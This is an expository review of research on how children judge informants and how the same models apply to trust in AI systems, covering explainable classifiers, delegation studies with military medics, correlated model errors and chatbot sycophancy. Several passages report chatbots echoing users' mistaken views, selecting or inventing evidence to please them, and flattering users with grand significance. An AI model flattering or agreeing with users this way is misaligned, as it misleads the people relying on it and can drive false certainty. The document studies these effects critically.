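Bonawitz and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Under stricter two-tailed tests, the first three experiments would each narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, but the pooled difference is large enough that this hardly matters. The fourth experiment rules out the possibility that the practice rounds had taught children to switch.

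The results show that children take an adult's knowledge into account even when the adult offers no information. They provide less evidence about whether children consider the adult's intent, because every experimenter was friendly. Children would also have produced the same results if they had merely learned to change their answers when a knowledgeable adult asks again. The account makes a more distinctive prediction, that children should stick with their answer if the adult is quick to criticise and slow to praise. Bonawitz and colleagues piloted a critical experimenter but stopped because the children became uncomfortable, so this prediction remains untested.

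### Simple cues or reasoning about minds

Most of this research is open to the objection that children may rely on cues that usually work, such as familiarity or confidence, without thinking about what anyone knows or wants. Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020) suggest in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* that both children and adults may use simple strategies of this kind. Oaksford suggests that children may avoid a person who calls a ball a shoe because the behaviour is bizarre. Two-process theories propose that children mostly rely on quick cues but sometimes reason about minds. Such a theory can fit almost any result unless it specifies when children use each process.

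*Preschoolers Continually Adjust Their Epistemic Trust Based on an Informant's Ongoing Accuracy* reports a sticker game in which an informant was wrong in one round out of four. The 120 children, aged four to seven, kept revising their trust as the rounds went on. This gradual updating cannot establish that children are Bayesian learners, because a child keeping a rough tally would also revise their trust in this way.

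A better test keeps the simple cues the same for both informants. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, told 64 four- and five-year-olds that one of two puppets had earlier peeked under three cups. One puppet named the animal under a cup and then lifted the cup. The other lifted the cup first and then named the animal. Both were always right and performed the same actions in a different order, but only the first must have known the answer before lifting the cup. Sixty-nine per cent of the children said this puppet had peeked, and 75 per cent said it knew what was under the last cup. In a later experiment, the puppets disagreed about the last cup, and children used the same inference to decide which to believe.

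By age four, many children can work out what someone knows from what that person does, but they don't always do so. Aboody and colleagues cite a finding that preschoolers failed to distinguish between a blindfolded person who misnamed an object and someone who misnamed it despite seeing it, although the blindfold is an obvious excuse.

Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, tested whether children judge speakers by usefulness as well as accuracy. One character told children that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but uninformative. Another said that a dibleur is a bird, which the children could not check. Of 114 children aged four to eleven, 98 judged the second type of speaker better at explaining, although counting errors alone would have given them no reason to. When that speaker's claims were plainly false, as in "a bird is a shoe", the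 preference reversed.

In a second study, Bernard and colleagues asked 159 children which of two speakers knew more. Children chose the more informative speaker, and from just under age five they did so even when the other speaker also gave details, but uninformative ones, such as that birds have eyes and a beak. Pedagogical sampling would explain this preference better than counting words, since a helpful person who knew more would have said more. The 2012 model could not represent this choice because every informant in it gives one label.

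### Confident mistakes

In a 2026 preprint, *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues studied calibration, a kind of evidence that Eaves and Shafto had excluded. An informant is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who admits to guessing and is wrong shows more self-knowledge than someone who is sure and wrong.

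In the first experiment, an informant told 296 adults which of two blocks would make a machine play music, and said either that she knew or that she was guessing. In the clearest version, the block she chose then failed all six times, and the other worked every time. She returned with two new blocks and said that this time she knew. Adults trusted her less if she had also said she knew the first time than if she had said she was guessing. Gelpí and colleagues compared four models, which tracked the informant's general knowledge, her self-knowledge, both or neither. The model that tracked both fitted best. Without any change to its settings, it also best predicted the ratings of 277 other adults in a second experiment, which is a stricter test than fitting each condition separately.

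Children behaved differently. The experiment included 118 three-year-olds, some of whom saw no test of the blocks and served as a baseline. Those who saw the first block fail stopped choosing it, but about 80 per cent of the children who went on to the new blocks followed the informant's advice again. Her earlier confidence made no clear difference. Gelpí and colleagues also reanalysed data from 2016 on four-year-olds and found that the best model tracked accuracy but not self-knowledge, though its lead over the full model only just reached their threshold for positive evidence.

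They then gave 145 new four-year-olds an easier comparison. In the main condition, with 49 children, two informants recommended the same wrong block, one confidently and one as a guess. Both later claimed to know about new blocks, but they disagreed. Adults in a similar task had favoured the one who had admitted to guessing, but the children split 55% to 45%, no different from chance. The model that tracked neither trait fitted best. The children clearly failed to use calibration, but this was a weak test of whether they used accuracy, since both informants had made the same mistake. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Gelpí and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which four-year-olds accepted the word of someone who had earlier said they did not know, but not of someone who had been confidently wrong.

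These results count against the idea that reasoning about knowledge stays constant while reasoning about intent develops. Between age four and adulthood, people seem to learn a lot about what an informant's confidence indicates. Gelpí and colleagues also describe a 2019 study in which Samuel Ronfard and Jonathan Lane tested responses to informants who were always wrong in a sticker game. Young children rejected the advice but often thought the informant was less smart, while adults suspected deliberate deception. That fits Shafto's view that younger children are slower to suspect bad intent. But a child who thought the informant was merely ignorant would have no reason to choose the other hiding place.

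The model that Gelpí and colleagues used has no term for intent, so it has to treat a confident mistake as overconfidence. The adults may instead have thought that the informant knew the answer and lied. Shafto's model would make the same prediction, because an informant who says "I know" and is wrong is less likely to be ignorant and more likely to have bad intent. Four-year-olds who reasoned this way would also have preferred the informant who admitted to guessing, but those in the final experiment did not.

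## From 2021: what the work implies about trust in AI systems

By 2021, Shafto's group was applying pedagogical sampling to explanations of AI systems. An explanation is evidence that someone picks for a learner, so its quality depends on what the learner will conclude from it. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong, Shafto and colleagues tried this with an image classifier, a program that labels photographs.

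### Predicting a classifier's answers

Participants saw a photograph and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and had to say which label the classifier had picked. Each participant made about 150 of these judgments without finding out whether they were right. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong twice as often as it was right.

Yang and colleagues built a second network to stand in for the human learner. As examples, they looked for two photographs from each category that would make this network likely to give the same answer as the classifier. They applied the same method to individual pixels to produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier's answer. The table compares 76 people who saw only the photograph with 66 who also saw examples and maps.

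| Answers that participants predicted correctly | Photograph only | With examples and maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent in every row, so people without help were worse than chance at predicting errors. Yang and colleagues attribute this to belief projection, in which people expect an AI system to judge a case as they would themselves. In support, they found that people predicted the classifier's correct answers better, and its mistakes worse, when the categories were more familiar.

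That pattern doesn't quite establish projection. Somebody who believed the classifier was accurate would also predict whatever label looked right to them, and would know the right label more often for familiar things. In terms of the 2012 model, whenever you are confident of the answer, you make the same prediction whether you expect an informant to share your beliefs or to be knowledgeable.

The improvement in spotting errors came from the saliency maps, which also made people doubt the classifier's correct answers. Examples made no reliable difference on average, but well-chosen ones helped people recognise when the classifier was right.

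The overall gain also depends on the unusual mix of photographs. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, explanations would improve overall prediction only for a classifier that was wrong more than about 36 per cent of the time. For a classifier that was right nine times out of ten, they would lower the overall score from 80 to 75 per cent. Explanations could still be worthwhile where missing an error does far more harm than doubting a correct answer.

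Later evidence on explanations is mixed too. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. On each of 1,440 questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. But players also trusted explanations because they contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, while coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was correct. When the team and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence score was almost useless for telling which was right.

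The teams of people and AI agents did better than either did alone. Gor and colleagues reported that the teams wrongly ignored correct suggestions at a rate of 3.9 per cent and gave up correct answers for wrong suggestions at a rate of 1.7 per cent. Neither figure should be taken as typical of people using AI today, because the players were experts at the task and the agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

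### Willingness to delegate

Shafto next worked on trust in AI as a manager of other people's research. In March 2022, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2022) announced In the Moment, a programme under Matt Turek on decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its main example was battlefield triage, where a medic must decide whom to treat first. Shafto joined the agency in September 2023, and DARPA's October podcast *When should machines decide?* (2024) introduces him as the programme's manager. In April 2026, DARPA's *Patrick Shafto* still listed him as a programme manager and a Rutgers professor. He also runs expMath, which aims to build an AI co-author for pure mathematics.

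The In the Moment programme uses a narrow definition of trust: a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek, 2024). Its hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to an AI system whose priorities match their own.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested this with 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured each person's priorities, such as how strongly they favoured casualties from their own unit and whether they would keep treating a patient or leave to look for others. Participants then rated their trust in several sets of AI decisions, which came from a system set to priorities close to theirs, a system set to very different priorities, and an unadjusted baseline system.

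Participants trusted the AI more when its decisions were more similar to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the systems differed on one priority and 0.23 when they differed on several. Similarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. When participants had to choose between the matched system and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time. These results are compatible because people may use a rating scale very differently and still agree on which of two systems they prefer.

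The slides reporting these results are undated but probably date from 2025 or earlier. They list cyber defence as a possible future direction, whereas *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, a company that worked on the programme, describes cybersecurity as the programme's second phase.

British military medics took part in related trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. According to the UK government's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), they reviewed decisions attributed to a medic and said whether they would delegate to that medic. The organisers told them only afterwards that the decisions came from an AI system, which was either aligned or misaligned with their priorities. This separates the effect of similar priorities from attitudes to machines, but it can't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine.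 The government's account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

Because the scenarios had no right answer, these studies measure willingness to delegate and cannot measure whether the trust was deserved. A medic who puts comrades first may well prefer an AI system that does the same, but that preference is not evidence that more patients would survive. Turek describes the aim as "appropriate trust", but showing that trust is appropriate requires an independent standard of good decisions.

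Chu and Huang (2026) built such a standard in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, although they tested language models instead of people. The rules of each of their 324 scenarios specify how reliable a partner is and what it costs to delegate, check or make a mistake, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios. The other six models often paid for checks that cost more than they were worth. An equivalent experiment with people would test calibrated trust much more directly than a trust rating can.

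In *Patrick Shafto*, an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, Shafto writes that his research on cooperation bears directly on AI existential safety because it deals with the long-run outcomes of interaction between people and AI. The work he cites includes proofs that communication between cooperating people and machines can withstand some mismatch in what they assume about each other, and research on how an AI system can become misaligned when it plans further ahead than the person it deals with. The second topic is closer to the gap in the 2012 model, whose informants never plan for how an answer will affect their own reputation.

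### A chatbot that agrees with everything

Shafto and colleagues did not apply the 2012 model to chatbots, so doing so is an extrapolation, but its terms carry over fairly well. Helpfulness in the model is a tendency in what an informant says, so it doesn't require the informant to want anything. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly define AI agents by what they do and leave open whether they have beliefs. They argue that people should trust such agents based on demonstrated competence, good habits of inquiry and claims that others can test. Competence and good habits of inquiry roughly correspond to knowledgeability and helpfulness, but the 2012 model assumes that a learner's tests work.

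A chatbot's correct answers to questions the user can already answer may not show that it is knowledgeable and helpful, yet the model's learner judges informants by such questions. Suppose a user correctly names four kitchen gadgets, and a chatbot that merely echoes the user agrees every time. Under the simplified rule, with four possible names for each gadget and priors of 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness, a knowledgeable and helpful informant would always give these answers, while an ignorant one would do so one time in 256. The learner would therefore put the probability that the chatbot is both knowledgeable and helpful at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.4/256), or about 0.996.

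The user then guesses the name of a fifth gadget, with no idea whether the guess is right, and the chatbot agrees. According to the model, the user's confidence in the guess should rise from 25 per cent to 99.7 per cent, although the chatbot has added no information.

The learner calculates correctly but has left out one possible informant, an echo, whose answers depend on what the learner has just said. Adding it is of limited help. A learner who starts with a 20 per cent probability that the chatbot is an echo, and divides the rest as before, will put that probability at 41 per cent after four agreements. Further agreement will hardly change it, because a knowledgeable helper and an echo both agree with every true statement. To tell them apart, the learner has to ask without suggesting an answer, or suggest one they know is wrong.

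Many real chatbots have a strong tendency to echo their users, though none does so all the time. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites 2025 tests in which models from seven families agreed with a user's mistaken opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average. People also find agreement persuasive. In the quiz tournaments, when a team gave a wrong answer that one AI teammate repeated while the other had the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

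Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens when such a conversation continues. A user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, which is more likely to be the one she currently favours. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply it reports one of them at random, and in a sycophantic reply it reports whatever best supports her opinion, even if that means making something up.

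When simulated users assumed that the chatbot was impartial, sycophancy in as few as 10 per cent of its replies made them more likely to become at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them became that sure. A chatbot that reported only true evidence, but selected it to please the user, also increased the risk, though by less.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and who inferred the truth and the degree of sycophancy together, much as the 2012 learner infers the truth together with the informant's traits. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, the user could usually detect the sycophancy. Selective but true evidence was harder to detect than invented evidence.

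The title makes the informed user's position sound worse than it is. If a user starts undecided and has a correct model of the chatbot, Bayes' rule limits her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the false claim to at most 1 in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy she considers possible. The large effects occur only when the user is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies. Many real users presumably are, and Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small rate affects a lot of people when a chatbot has a billion users.

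Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot, GPT-5.1, their current guess and how sure they were. After each of the first two rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
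| --- | --- |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% |

Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel more certain, although the sequence fits the true rule equally well. The ordinary chatbot increased people's confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm their guesses. As in the flowerpot problem, true evidence misleads a learner who is wrong about how it was chosen. It's less clear that flattery explains the ordinary chatbot's result, since a chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12 because it is the obvious next example, with the same effect on the participant.

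*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. The logs come from people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Good at one subject, bad at another

The 2012 model gives each informant a single tendency to be knowledgeable, whatever the subject. This simplification is reasonable for a stranger naming household objects, but poor for an AI system that may be excellent at one subject and unreliable at another. Four correct answers about kitchen gadgets are weak evidence that a chatbot will be right about tax law. The learner's checks may also be biased towards the chatbot's strengths, because people can only check what they already know, and much of that is common knowledge that AI systems have probably seen many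 times in training.

People do make some distinctions of this kind. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian university students whether they would consult an AI system or a person about 30 imagined problems. The students tended to choose AI for factual questions and people for social ones. Modelling of their choices and response times suggested that they had almost no general bias towards either, and that their preference depended on the kind of problem. But the students never received any advice, so the study doesn't show whether they were right to trust AI with factual questions.

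The quiz tournaments provide a better test because the players could see how well their AI teammates did. On questions where an AI agent could answer on its own, a team could mute it for the rest of the game. Teams did this up to 30 per cent more often on subjects that the agents found hard, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and together these teams got 79 per cent of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight, although 73 per cent of mutings came later than the ideal moment. So people can learn where an AI system is weak, at least when they find out within seconds whether it was right, but someone who asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice may never find out.

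### When several AI systems agree

The 2012 model treats agreement between informants as strong evidence because it assumes that they make mistakes independently. AI systems often make correlated mistakes, and when they do, a user who doubts one chatbot and gets the same answer from another has weaker evidence than the model implies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models may therefore make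 a second opinion less independent.

The same problem appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but a user could not have known which one.

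A rough calculation shows how much shared errors matter to a learner. If two chatbots are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four possible answers, and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is about 98 per cent likely to be right. If instead the second chatbot fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer in 87 per cent of those shared failures, as in the Colombian study, an answer they agree on is only about 89 per cent likely to be right. The second chatbot still helps, but a learner who assumed independence would expect about one error in 50 agreed answers when the rate is about one in nine.
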